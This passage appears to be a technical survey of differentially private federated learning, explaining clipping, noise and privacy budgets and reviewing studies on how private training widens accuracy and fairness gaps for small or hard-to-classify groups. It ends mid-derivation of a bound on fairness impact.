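# Differential privacy in federated learning: effects on group fairness and on accuracy under distribution shift

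## How private federated training works and how group gaps are measured

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the many parties that hold it, such as phones, hospitals or banks. These parties, called clients, send a central server only changes to the model. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the model can reveal about any one person or client. Engineers usually enforce it by shrinking the largest changes and adding random noise, and both steps tend to reduce accuracy. It is an open question whether accuracy falls equally for everyone or more for some demographic groups than for others. The loss may also grow when people use the model in conditions unlike those it was trained in. Studies of these effects are hard to compare, partly because they protect different things and measure different gaps.

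### One round of federated averaging

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "federated learning" and its standard algorithm, federated averaging. One motivating case was the phone keyboard, which learns best from what people type, including passwords and private messages. The server starts with random values for the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each round then runs as follows.

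1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model.
2. Each chosen client splits its own data into small batches. For every batch it computes the gradient, the direction in which the model's error rises fastest, and moves the parameters a short step the opposite way. A client with n examples, batches of size B and E passes over its data takes E·n/B such steps.
3. The client returns its altered model to the server.
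4. The server averages the returned models, weighting each client by its number of examples. The average is the model for the next round.

Whether averaging neural networks works can depend on their starting values. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images. When the networks started from different random values, their average performed badly. When they started from the same values, the average did better on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging meets this second condition because it starts every client from a common model in each round. Its local training steps also reduced the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100, compared with a version in which each client computes and sends one gradient per round.

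Training data can leak even if it never leaves the client. If a model works on word counts, the nonzero entries in a client's gradient show which words the user typed. *Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) surveys attacks that rebuild training images almost pixel for pixel from uploaded gradients, and others that infer from a finished model whether a given record was in the training data.

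### Clipping, noise and the budget

The private version of the algorithm, DP-FedAvg, comes from McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*. The server now selects each client independently with probability q, so the number of participants varies from round to round. A selected client trains as before and computes its update Δ, the difference between the parameters it ends with and those it received. If the length of the update, ‖Δ‖, exceeds a fixed bound C, the client scales it down before sending it:

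clip(Δ) = Δ · min(1, C / ‖Δ‖)

Clipping changes the length of the update and leaves its direction alone. The server adds up the clipped updates, each with a weight of at most 1, and divides by qW, the total weight that it expects in a round. (With equal weights, qW is simply the expected number of clients.) One client more or less can therefore move the average by at most C/(qW). To hide a movement of that size, the server adds to every parameter an independent draw from a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution with standard deviation

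σ = z · C / (qW)

and applies the result to the model. The noise multiplier z sets how large the noise is relative to the most that one client can contribute.

Private training works better with large populations because of the division by qW. In the keyboard-style language model of McMahan and colleagues, a bound of 15 and 5,000 clients per round gave σ = 0.003, or z = 1. With 1,250 clients and the same bound and z, σ was four times as large. Estimated accuracy at predicting the next word was then 16.33%, compared with 17.49% with the larger rounds and 17.62% without noise. Choosing C is a compromise because a tight bound distorts many legitimate updates and a loose one requires more noise. Both effects may hurt under-represented groups more than others.

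Every round uses some of the privacy budget ε, the number that sets the strength of the guarantee. The simplest way to track the total is to add up the ε of each analysis, so ten analyses at ε = 0.1 use at most ε = 1. Over thousands of rounds that sum becomes too large to be useful, so McMahan and colleagues used a moments accountant, a procedure that computes a much tighter bound on the total. It relies on clients being selected at random, which means an outsider cannot tell whether a given client took part in a given round. With a million clients, about 1,000 of them per round and z = 1, the total ε is 1.17 after one round, 1.28 after a thousand and 8.13 after a million. With 10,000 clients per round, it is 1.73 after one round and 187 after a million. Larger rounds therefore use up the budget faster, though they also dilute the noise in the model.

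In 2017, a private model trained on a public dataset of 763,430 users matched the 17.5% accuracy of ordinary training at ε = 4.6, but required about sixty times the computation. That accuracy is an average over all users, so it can stay the same while most users gain a little and a few lose a lot.

### What the guarantee permits

Let M be a randomised training procedure, and let D and D′ be neighbouring datasets, identical except that one of them contains one more unit of data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

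Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

At ε = 1 and δ = 0, no outcome can be more than e ≈ 2.72 times as likely with a person's data as without it. The privacy blog Ted is writing things describes an attacker who knows every record in the dataset except the target's and has some suspicion that the target is in it. Another post on the blog shows that seeing the output can change this attacker's odds by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 1, an attacker who began at 50% can get to about 73%, and one who began at 10% can get to about 23%. At ε = 4.6, an attacker who began at 50% can get to 99%. These are worst-case limits, and a real attacker may learn much less. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, showed that guarantees about an attacker's inferences also hold when δ > 0.

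The δ term allows for rare failures. A procedure that publishes the full record of one person chosen at random from n people can satisfy the definition with δ just above 1/n. Near and Darais (2023) use this example in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to explain why δ must be much smaller than 1/n. With Gaussian noise, the guarantee still holds at a smaller δ, but with a larger ε, so it does not fail this abruptly.

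Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) propose three tiers of privacy protection in *How to DP-fy ML*, a practical guide from Google. They call ε ≤ 1 strong and ε ≤ 10 reasonable for many applications, but do not accept a value above 10 as sufficient evidence of anonymity by itself. Near and Darais also treat ε ≤ 1 as the conservative choice, and note that many deployments have used values as high as 20.

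### Where the noise goes and what it protects

The version above is central differential privacy, which trusts the server to receive each client's update and add the noise afterwards. It needs the least noise for a given guarantee, but, as NIST points out in an explainer, people often want privacy because they distrust whoever collects the data.

In local differential privacy, each client must add enough noise to hide its update before anything leaves the device. If each of n clients adds noise of size 1, the noise in the sum has size √n. With 10,000 clients, that is 100 times the noise a trusted server would have added.

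Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn only the sum of the clients' updates, is a compromise between the two. Each of the n clients can then add noise of size only 1/√n, which is too little to protect it alone but adds up to noise of size 1 in the sum. *Enforcing Fairness in Private Federated Learning* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Granqvist and colleagues, 2021) builds on this arrangement and accepts its main restriction, which is that the protocol can compute only sums. The server must therefore measure even each group's performance from noisy totals.

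Designers also choose the unit of data that the guarantee covers. Client-level privacy covers everything one client holds, which on phones is usually one user's whole history. Example-level privacy covers one record, and training then clips each example's gradient, whereas DP-FedAvg clips each client's update. Near and Darais illustrate the difference with a customer who bought 610 of the 632 pumpkin spice lattes sold in a month. Protection for a single purchase hides whether the customer bought one latte more or less, but not whether they bought fewer than 30 or more than 200.

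The right unit to protect depends on who the clients are. With five hospitals, client-level privacy would have to hide a whole hospital's presence, and by the formula for σ, the noise on each parameter would be a thousand times as large as with five thousand phones. Work on hospitals and banks therefore tends to protect individual records instead. Xue and Yu (2026) do this in *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy* and let each site set its own ε and δ.

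The ε values from these settings are not directly comparable. A guarantee for records can be converted into one for people, but it becomes much weaker. In an example from Ponomareva and colleagues, each user contributes at most 20 examples, and an example-level ε of 2 becomes a user-level ε of 40, while δ rises from 10⁻²⁴ to about 5 × 10⁻⁶. The meaning of ε also depends on how neighbouring datasets are defined. Some definitions add or remove a record, and others replace one record with another. The same ε is about twice as strong under replacement, because swapping a −1 for a +1 changes a sum by 2, while adding a record changes it by 1. *Advancing Personalized Federated Learning* (Galli, Jung and colleagues, 2023) uses a variant called metric privacy, in which ε multiplies the distance between two clients' parameters, so its ε values are on a different scale.

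Even with the unit fixed, ε depends on δ. Near and Darais give an example in which the same mechanism, with the same amount of noise, has ε = 1.45 at δ = 10⁻² and ε = 4.39 at δ = 10⁻²⁰. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, show that a realistic mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. They also show that a single (ε, δ) pair can greatly understate a mechanism's privacy. For one image classifier, a full analysis proves that an attacker who wrongly flags 10% of non-members as members can identify at most 61% of members, whereas the best bound available from the pair alone is 99.95%.

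They recommend reporting one number from a different family of guarantees, Gaussian differential privacy, which fits this kind of training almost exactly. Experts in *We Need a Standard* (2025), a study toward developing a privacy label, wanted the label to include much more than ε, such as δ, the unit of privacy, the mechanism and the deployment model. Until authors routinely report such details, the safest comparison is within a single study, between a private model and the same model trained without privacy. The difference between the two, in accuracy or in a fairness gap, is the privacy penalty.

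### Group gaps on one table

Suppose a bank's model decides on 1,000 loan applications, 800 from group A and 200 from group B, and the bank later learns who would have repaid.

| | Would repay, approved | Would repay, refused | Would default, approved | Would default, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 320 | 80 | 80 | 320 |
| Group B | 52 | 28 | 12 | 108 |

Approval is the positive prediction. The usual fairness measures all come from these eight numbers.

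| Measure | What it compares | Group A | Group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | Share of all applicants whom the model approves | 50% | 32% | 18 points |
| Disparate impact ratio | The same two shares, as a ratio | 50% | 32% | 0.64 |
| Equal opportunity gap | Share of good borrowers whom the model approves (true positive rate) | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
| Equalized odds | True positive rate, and also the share of bad borrowers whom the model approves (false positive rate) | 80% and 20% | 65% and 10% | 15 and 10 points |
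| Accuracy gap | Share of correct decisions | 80% | 80% | 0 points |

The model is equally accurate for A and B, but it is much more likely to refuse a good borrower from B than one from A. Wrong refusals make up half of its errors for A and most of its errors for B, and the rest are wrong approvals. A study that reports only accuracy by group would not reveal this difference.

Demographic parity and equal opportunity can also give different results. In the table, half of group A would repay but only 40% of group B, so a perfect model would have an equal opportunity gap of zero and a demographic parity gap of 10 points. Galli and colleagues note that forcing demographic parity often reduces accuracy considerably, which is why researchers later proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues recommend equal opportunity when people want the positive outcome, such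 as a loan or a job, and accuracy when neither outcome is clearly the good one. If noise damaged the model so badly that it refused everybody, the demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds gaps would all be zero, so a narrower gap can be judged an improvement only by also looking at the accuracy for each group.

Papers differ in how they compute the same measure. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues compare each group with the whole population. Good borrowers in group B are refused 35% of the time, against 22.5% for good borrowers overall, so the equal opportunity gap is 12.5 points instead of 15 for the same model. Xue and Yu keep the sign of the demographic parity gap, which shows which group the model favours, whereas Galli and colleagues take the absolute value. Some studies report how far the disparate impact ratio lies from 1 (here 0.36). Reporting equalized odds as one number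 requires choosing either the larger of its two gaps or their mean.

These measurements are less certain when groups are small. Group B has only 80 good borrowers, and if the thousand applicants are a random sample, the 15-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points. A privacy penalty of two or three points on a test set this size could easily be due to chance.

### Group fairness and client fairness

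Everything in the table concerns demographic groups, but much of the federated learning literature uses "fairness" to mean that the model should perform about equally well for every client. Chen and colleagues trace this concern to the averaging step, which gives more weight to clients with more data, so the shared model fits them best. They distinguish client fairness from group fairness, but papers use the term "accuracy parity" for both. In their survey it means even accuracy across clients, while Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues use it to mean even accuracy across demographic groups.

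A model can have client fairness without group fairness, or the reverse. If the thousand applicants are spread over branches so that each branch has the same mix of groups and outcomes, every branch gets 80% accuracy and client fairness is perfect, but good borrowers from B are no better off. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues raise a related worry, that a model which works well for most users can score well on evenness even if all the badly served users belong to one group. The two kinds of fairness nearly coincide only when clients are sorted by group, as when each hospital serves a different community. A result about variation across clients is therefore weak evidence about gaps by race, sex or age unless the researchers also report who the clients are.

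### Three differences in distribution

Papers on private federated learning use "non-IID", "heterogeneity" and "shift" for several different situations, and a finding about one does not apply to the others.

Client heterogeneity means that the clients differ from one another during training. For example, each person's phone holds that person's photographs. If examples were assigned to clients at random, each client's error would on average equal the error over all the data. McMahan and colleagues warn in their 2016 paper that when examples are not assigned this way, a client's error can be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the overall error, and the local steps of different clients may move the model in different directions. Even when clients differ, their pooled data can still match the population on which the model will be used.

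Test shift is a difference between the pooled training data and the data the model is later tested or used on. Federated systems can cause it by accident. Phones typically train only while they are charging and on unmetered wi-fi, and McMahan and colleagues point out that speakers of American English are likely to plug in at different times from speakers of British English. A model may therefore learn mostly from people whose phones were available for training, then be used by people whose phones weren't. Test shift can also come from changes unrelated to federation, such as a new hospital, a new camera or a later year.

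The last difference is between public pretraining data and private data. Private training from scratch can greatly reduce accuracy. Ponomareva and colleagues cite a 2022 image classifier that reached 32.4% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, at ε = 8, against 76.8% for the same model trained without privacy. Developers therefore often train first on public data, without noise, and use the private data only to adjust the model at the end. How much this helps depends on how closely the public data resemble the private data. People write chat messages differently from Wikipedia articles, for example, and a group that seldom appears in public data may benefit less from pretraining than others.

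Client heterogeneity and test shift vary independently. An experiment that splits photographs unevenly among a hundred simulated clients and tests on a random sample of the same collection has strong client heterogeneity but no test shift. A consortium of similar hospitals that sends its model to another country has little heterogeneity but possibly a large shift. If both models lose accuracy under differential privacy, the causes may be quite different, and a remedy for uneven clients may not help the patients abroad.

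## The view that clipping and noise cost smaller groups the most

At the privacy budgets used in practice, the definition of differential privacy does not by itself imply that a model can learn little about a small group. With δ = 0, adding or removing a group of ten records changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^(10ε). At ε = 0.1 this limit is about 2.72, so the model can hardly reflect the group. At ε = 6 it is e^60, which rules out almost nothing. Zhao, Rehn and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping*, conclude that such bounds are too weak to explain the losses that researchers observe. The explanation must therefore be the clipping and noise that training uses to enforce the guarantee.

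Chen and colleagues state the usual view for federated learning, which is that privacy tends to reduce accuracy more for disadvantaged groups because they have less data. A good deal of evidence supports the claim that these groups lose more accuracy, but it is less certain that having less data is the reason.

### The experiments of 2019

*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) compared the accuracy of the same networks, trained with and without privacy, for each group. Later papers still build on its results. Most of the experiments used differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), the usual method for example-level privacy on data held in one place.

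| Task | Larger group | Smaller group | ε | Effect of privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from a photograph | 29,500 lighter-skinned faces | 500 darker-skinned faces | Target below 10 | Larger fall for darker-skinned faces |
| Sentiment of tweets | 60,000 in Standard American English | 1,000 in African-American English | 3.87 and 8.99 | Almost none for the larger group, a large fall for the smaller |
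| Broad type of plant or animal | 20,574 birds in the largest class | 1,119 ray-finned fishes in the smallest | 4.67 | Slight for large classes, clearly worse for small ones |
| Handwritten digits (the MNIST collection) | About 6,000 images of most digits | 500 images of the digit 8 | 6.23 | 99% to 98% for the digit 2, 97% to 77% for the digit 8 |

In a further test, on guessing age from 60,000 photographs, they split people into 72 subgroups by age, gender and skin colour. Differential privacy reduced accuracy most for subgroups on which the ordinary model was already weak, which they described as the poor becoming poorer. They also cite earlier work which found that attacks on trained models hit under-represented groups hardest. If both findings hold, differential privacy often reduces accuracy most for the people who most need its protection.

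Some of these results are weaker than they look. The gender test set had 5,000 images in the same proportions as the training set, so only about 83 showed darker-skinned faces. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error for those faces is about nine percentage points. To make the tweets easier to learn, the researchers gave 90% of them an emoji that matched both the sentiment and the group. The private model therefore failed on African-American English partly because it did not learn a rare emoji.

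The digits are the most informative case, because the researchers could switch clipping and noise on and off. Without either, accuracy on the 8s was 97%. Clipping alone reduced it to 93%, and so did noise alone. Together they reduced it to 77%, a loss of 20 points, although the separate losses add up to only eight. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that the model can still learn the 8s under noise alone because their gradients are long enough to stand out. With both clipping and noise, the average length of the gradients for the 8s fell from 170 early on to 110 after 60 passes over the data, while for the other digits it fell from 23 to 11. Clipping reduced gradients of either length to 1, and noise of a similar size then swamped the few that came from 8s.

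Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's one federated experiment used a month of Reddit posts by 80,000 users. They trained language models to predict the next word, and for the private model DP-FedAvg clipped each user's whole update. The private and ordinary models both reached about 18% accuracy, so privacy did not seem to reduce average accuracy. But the private model did worse for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words. It did about as well as the ordinary model for users with large vocabularies, and much better for those with the smallest, who had posted mainly emojis and symbols that preprocessing replaced with one placeholder. The private model tended to predict the most popular words. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that simple texts produce small updates, which are not clipped and reinforce one another.

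This is evidence about client fairness, since the groups were users with different vocabularies. The losses did not rise steadily with vocabulary. The privacy guarantee was also very weak. With 100 users per round, a clipping bound of 10 and σ = 0.001, the noise multiplier z is 0.01, a hundredth of its value in McMahan and colleagues' 2017 language model.

### One hundred gradients

Clipping can reduce a minority group's influence on the model. Suppose a batch contains 90 majority examples with gradients of length 1 and 10 minority examples, which the model fits less well, with gradients of length 4. If all gradients within each group point the same way, the majority's add up to 90 and the minority's to 40, so the minority contributes 31% of the total. Clipping at C = 1 leaves the majority's gradients unchanged but cuts each minority gradient to length 1. The minority's sum falls to 10, which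 is 10% of the new total.

Noise with a standard deviation of 5 in every direction amounts to about 6% of the majority's summed signal and 50% of the minority's.

Raising C to 4 would restore the minority's 31% share, but the noise has to grow in proportion to C, from 5 to 20. The noise would then be 22% of the majority's signal and still 50% of the minority's, as it is for any C up to 4. Lowering C from 4 to 1 gives the majority a cleaner signal but reduces the minority's influence. A developer who tunes C for overall accuracy may well make that trade without noticing.

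Noise tends to average out over many steps, but the effect of clipping does not. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this without any privacy noise, by estimating the mean of a dataset in which 60% of the points lie near 0 and 40% near 1. The right answer is 0.4. Each point pulls the estimate towards itself with a strength equal to its distance from the estimate, up to the clipping limit C. If C is fixed at 0.1, the estimate settles at about 0.07, where the weak pulls from the points near 0 balance the clipped pulls from the points near 1. Longer training would not move it. They studied adaptive clipping, which adjusts C during training to follow the lengths of the gradients. In their run, C kept shrinking, the update turned into a majority vote, and the estimate went to 0 even though 40% of the points lay near 1.

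Client-level privacy changes the calculation because the algorithm clips one update per client, and that update combines the data of everyone the client holds. Suppose the same hundred examples are spread over ten clients, and each client sends the average gradient of its ten examples. Suppose also that the two groups' gradients are orthogonal, as they would be if the groups depended on different parameters. The result at C = 1 then depends on how the groups are distributed across the clients.

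| Distribution of the examples | Minority's share of the pull before clipping | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Every client holds nine majority examples and one minority example | 31% | 31% |
| Five clients hold eight and two, and five hold only majority examples | 31% | 29% |
| Nine clients hold only majority examples and one holds only minority examples | 31% | 10% |

Clipping shortens all parts of an update by the same factor, so a minority whose data is on the same clients as the majority's keeps its share of the update. Most phones belong to one person, so they are close to the bottom row, while a hospital that treats a mixed population is closer to the top. Clipping whole updates also reduces some clients' influence for reasons unrelated to groups. For example, in federated averaging, a client with more data takes more local steps, which can make its update longer and therefore more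 heavily clipped.

### A group's extra loss in one step

Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, turned this reasoning into a formula for DP-SGD. Let θ be the model's parameters and L_a(θ) the average loss (the error that training tries to reduce) of group a. Let g_a be the gradient of that loss and H_a its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A second-order Taylor expansion estimates the loss after a small move v:

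L_a(θ + v) ≈ L_a(θ) + g_a · v + ½ vᵀ H_a v

An ordinary step is v = −ηg, where g is the average gradient over everybody and η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. A private step is v = −ηḡ + ξ. Here ḡ is the average of the clipped gradients, and ξ is random noise with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. Averaged over the noise, every term that contains ξ only once disappears, and ½ ξᵀ H_a ξ becomes ½ tr(H_a Σ), where tr (the trace) is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Subtracting the ordinary step from the private one leaves

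extra loss of group a ≈ g_a · b + ½ tr(H_a Σ), where b = η(g − ḡ)

The vector b is the clipping bias, which is how far and in what direction clipping shifts the end of the step. The subtraction also leaves a small term for clipping's effect on the curvature part. This term is multiplied by η², and Tran and colleagues found it negligible in their experiments. The same expansion applies to DP-FedAvg if b is the shift that clipping causes in the average client update, but it is less accurate because each round moves the parameters further.

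In the example of the hundred gradients, with the two groups' gradients at right angles, clipping reduces the minority's part of the average gradient from 0.4 to 0.1. The minority's own gradient has length 4, so its loss after the step is 4 × 0.3η = 1.2η higher than it would be without clipping. An unclipped step would have lowered that loss by about 1.6η, so clipping removes three quarters of the minority's improvement and none of the majority's. If the two groups' gradients pointed in opposite directions, the majority's loss would be 0.3η lower with clipping than without it, because the minority's gradient would offset less of the majority's.

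The noise term depends on curvature. When the noise is independent for each parameter with standard deviation σ before the learning rate is applied, the term is ½ η²σ² tr(H_a), so everyone receives the same noise and the groups with the most curved loss suffer most from it. For a simple linear classifier, Tran and colleagues show that the trace for one example with input x is proportional to

(1 − Σₖ pₖ²) · ‖x‖²

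where pₖ is the probability that the model gives to class k. The first factor is largest when the model is undecided between the classes and zero when it is certain. With two classes it is 0.5 at even odds and about 0.02 when the model is 99% sure, so the undecided example has 25 times the curvature.

Accuracy suffers on undecided examples because they are close to the decision boundary, where a small change in score can change the predicted class. Suppose a classifier predicts yes for any score above zero, and privacy noise shifts scores by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation 0.5. The noise changes the prediction 16% of the time for an example with a score of 0.5, but only about once in 30,000 times for one with a score of 2. A group whose members mostly score near zero will therefore lose many correct predictions to noise that has little effect on a group with scores far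 from zero.

The second factor, ‖x‖², is the squared length of the input. Inputs with extreme values are long, and in a linear classifier they also produce long gradients, so clipping and noise both raise the loss on them. Tran and colleagues found, as predicted, that groups with larger traces and longer inputs had more extra loss on small tabular datasets. They also proved that one group must lose more from clipping than another if a very strict condition holds. For a minority of 10%, with C and the length of the majority's gradient both equal to 1, the minority's gradient would need a length of about 51 to meet that condition. The minority in the example has a gradient of length 4 and still loses more, so the theorem leaves out many cases of real harm.

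The formula also compares one private step with one ordinary step from the same starting point. Over a whole training run the two models diverge, so the step-by-step estimates do not add up to the final difference between them.

### When clipping turns the step

Clipping preserves each gradient's direction, but clipping only some of the gradients in a batch changes the direction of their sum, an effect called gradient misalignment. In the hundred-gradient example with groups at right angles, the unclipped sum points 24° away from the majority's direction, and the clipped sum points only 6° away. Clipping shortens the sum by just 8%, but leaves it with little component in the minority's direction.

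Esipova, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, argue that this change in direction causes most of the damage from clipping. A step that is too short still lowers the loss, and a higher learning rate can make up for it. A step in the wrong direction may not lower the loss, and because clipping affects the same groups every time, the error builds up. To test this, they trained two models without noise on a set of digits with few 8s. One model took steps with the original direction and the clipped length, and the other used the clipped direction and the original length.

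| Error kept from clipping | Accuracy on 2s | Accuracy on 8s |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 99.0% | 93.5% |
| Direction only | 96.8% | 84.1% |

Their theory refines the account of Tran and colleagues in the same way. Long gradients put a group at a disadvantage only when clipping them changes the angle between the group's gradient and the model's update. In the example, that angle grows from 66° to 84° for the minority, and at 90° the update would not lower the minority's loss.

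The experiment ranks the two errors that clipping causes, but it added no noise, so it can't rank clipping against noise. In the 2019 digit runs, accuracy on the 8s fell four points with clipping alone and twenty with clipping and noise together, so errors in direction can't explain the whole drop.

Esipova and colleagues found that training with both clipping and noise reduced accuracy much more for some groups than for others. On digits, with 8s making up about 1% of the data, private training at ε = 5.90 lowered accuracy from 98.0% to 89.0% for 2s and from 84.3% to 26.3% for 8s. They also trained a model at ε = 2.49 to tell men from women in photographs of celebrities. Its accuracy fell by 9.3 points for people without glasses and 15.7 points for people with them. Glasses appeared in 12% of the men's photographs and 2% of the women's, and photographs with glasses were harder to classify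 even without privacy. When the smaller group is also harder to classify, the results cannot show whether its size or its difficulty explains the larger drop.

### Small groups and hard groups

Xu, Du and Wu (2020), in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, separated the effect of a group's size from that of its difficulty by changing the number of examples in the group. They used digits and two census datasets, Adult and Dutch, on which they predicted income. The last column shows how much accuracy each group lost under differential privacy.

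| Dataset | Training and test examples | ε | Accuracy without privacy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, original | 30,527 men, 14,695 women | 3.10 | Men 76.1%, women 91.2% | Men 7.4, women 2.8 |
| Adult, equal numbers | 14,000 men, 14,000 women | 3.99 | Men 74.8%, women 89.9% | Men 5.4, women 1.9 |
| Dutch, original | 30,273 men, 30,147 women | 2.66 | Men 80.1%, women 77.4% | Men 15.3, women 4.7 |
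| Dutch, fewer women | 30,000 men, 10,000 women | 3.29 | Men 83.4%, women 70.6% | Men 8.6, women 24.0 |

On the Adult dataset, men outnumber women two to one but still lose more accuracy under private training. Their incomes are harder to predict, and their gradients remain larger in the private model. On the original Dutch dataset, the groups are equally large, but men lose three times as much accuracy as women. Men had the higher accuracy before private training and women were ahead by eight percentage points afterward, so the group that starts with lower accuracy does not always lose more.

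Group size still affects how much accuracy a group loses. When Xu and colleagues removed two thirds of the women from the Dutch dataset, the pattern reversed and accuracy for women fell by 24 points. With about 6,000 images of each digit, accuracy fell by 8.5 points on 2s and 7.2 points on 8s, but with only 500 images of 8s, accuracy on them fell by 68 points. Weighting each group's examples inversely to its size equalised the losses on the digits at about 15 points each, but had no effect on the gap in the Adult dataset.

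Tran and colleagues found that group size mattered much less. When they varied the ratio of group sizes in three tabular datasets, they saw no noticeable change in gradient lengths or extra loss. The results probably disagree because groups differ in how much one group's data helps a model learn about another. If two groups' gradients point in similar directions, training on the majority's examples also improves the model for the minority, so having few minority examples does little harm. By contrast, training on thousands of 2s teaches a model much less about 8s.

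The formulas also differ in how they depend on group size. The noise term ½ tr(H_a Σ) doesn't include group size, because it measures the damage that the noise added in one step does to an average member. Xu and colleagues bound the error in a group's own average gradient, and their bound divides the noise by the number of the group's examples in the batch. In the hundred-gradient example, that gives 5/10 for the minority and 5/90 for the majority. Both formulas can be right, because noise may do equal damage to two groups in one step while the larger group has a clearer signal for repairing that damage in the next.

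Clipping can also reduce accuracy for a group that is hard to learn, even when all groups are the same size. Fashion-MNIST has the same number of clothing images in each of its ten classes, but pullovers, coats and shirts are easy to confuse. Zhao and colleagues found that adaptive clipping greatly reduced accuracy on the hardest class in this dataset. As the model fits the easy classes better, their gradients shrink and the clipping bound falls. The lower bound then cuts more from the gradients of the harder classes, which reduces their influence on the model.

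Recent theory puts size back beside difficulty. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, analysed a small image network of a kind that the smooth formulas above do not strictly cover. They derived an upper limit on each group's test loss, and the part of it due to privacy noise is proportional to

σ · (‖u‖ + s) / (C · γ · ‖u‖)

Here ‖u‖ is the strength of the feature that identifies the group's examples, s is the typical size of the irrelevant background in the data, and γ is the group's share of the data. One of their synthetic datasets, with s = 2, had a group with 44% of the examples and a feature strength of 4, and another with 11% and a strength of 0.5. The privacy part of the limit is about 13 times as large for the second group. A factor of 4 comes from its smaller size and a factor of 3.3 from its weaker feature. When they trained the network, the differences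 in loss between groups widened as the noise increased. But the small groups in that experiment mostly had weak features, so it doesn't separate the effect of size from that of feature strength.

The same reasoning applies within a group, where clipping and noise can harm accuracy more for unusual examples than for typical ones. On ordinary digits at ε = 3, Xu and Chen found that the images a private model misclassified were more often badly written. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) derives an error bound that rises faster with noise for rare, atypical examples than for typical ones. A demographic group's average accuracy can therefore hide a large drop for its most unusual members, even in the majority group.

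How much accuracy a small group loses also depends heavily on the training settings. Three of these studies trained on digits with few 8s at an ε of about 6, and accuracy on 8s fell by 20 points in one, 58 in another and 68 in the third. The runs with the 20-point and 68-point losses used the same network size, clipping bound (C) and noise multiplier, but their learning rates were 0.05 and 0.01 respectively. Xu and colleagues, who reported the 68-point loss, then raised C from 1 to 5 without changing the noise multiplier or ε, and the loss fell to 11 points. When nearly every gradient exceeds the bound, raising C lengthens each step much as a higher learning rate does, so much of the original loss probably came from a model that had not finished learning. A clear difference remained at C = 5, where the 2s lost only 1.5 points. But *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) re-examines a line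 of work that attributes most of the disparity to reusing settings chosen for ordinary training.

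## The view that the harm is bounded and often avoidable

More optimistic researchers accept that private training can produce models that work badly for small groups, but argue that this mostly happens when the private model is poor overall. They also argue, with support from a theorem, that a private model close to a good ordinary model must treat each group much as the ordinary model does. Whether developers can get close enough in practice is an empirical question. Retuning the training settings, optimising for the worst-off group and starting from a pretrained model have had mixed results. The main experiments all used data held in one place.

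### Why similar models have similar gaps

Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*, start from how confidently a model makes each prediction. Suppose a model h gives every possible label a score and predicts the label with the highest one. For an example x whose true label is y, the confidence margin is

ρ(h, x, y) = h(x, y) − (the highest score of any other label)

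The margin is positive when the model is right, negative when it is wrong and close to zero when it is undecided. The theorem assumes that a small change in the parameters can only change the margin a little:

|ρ(h, x, y) − ρ(h′, x, y)| ≤ L · ‖h − h′‖

A function that satisfies such a limit is called Lipschitz continuous. The constant L may differ between examples, and for a linear model it is 2‖x‖.

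Let d be the distance ‖h − h′‖ between the ordinary and the private model. No margin can move by more than L · d, so a prediction can switch between right and wrong only if |ρ| is at most L · d to begin with. A group's accuracy therefore changes by no more than the share of its members who have margins that small. Markov's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits this share by an average:

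change in accuracy of group a ≤ d · (average of L/|ρ| over group a)

The group can be any set of people, including only the good borrowers in a demographic group, so the result covers true positive rates as well as accuracy. The usual fairness gaps are all calculated from such rates. For equal opportunity, with each group compared to the whole population, the gap changes by at most χ · d, where χ is the average of L/|ρ| over the group's good borrowers plus the same average over all good borrowers. A group whose members are mostly near the decision boundary has a large χ and therefore a weaker guarantee. Tran and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method. In their formula, noise does the most damage to examples with uncertain predictions.

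The remaining step is to limit d, and this requires stronger assumptions. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some amount μ in every direction and so has a single best model. Its gradient must also never be longer than some constant Λ. The simplest private method, output perturbation, finds the best model and adds Gaussian noise to its parameters. With p parameters and n training records, the private model then satisfies, with probability at least 1 − ζ,

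d ≤ Λ · √(32 · p · ln(1.25/δ) · ln(2/ζ)) / (μ · n · ε)

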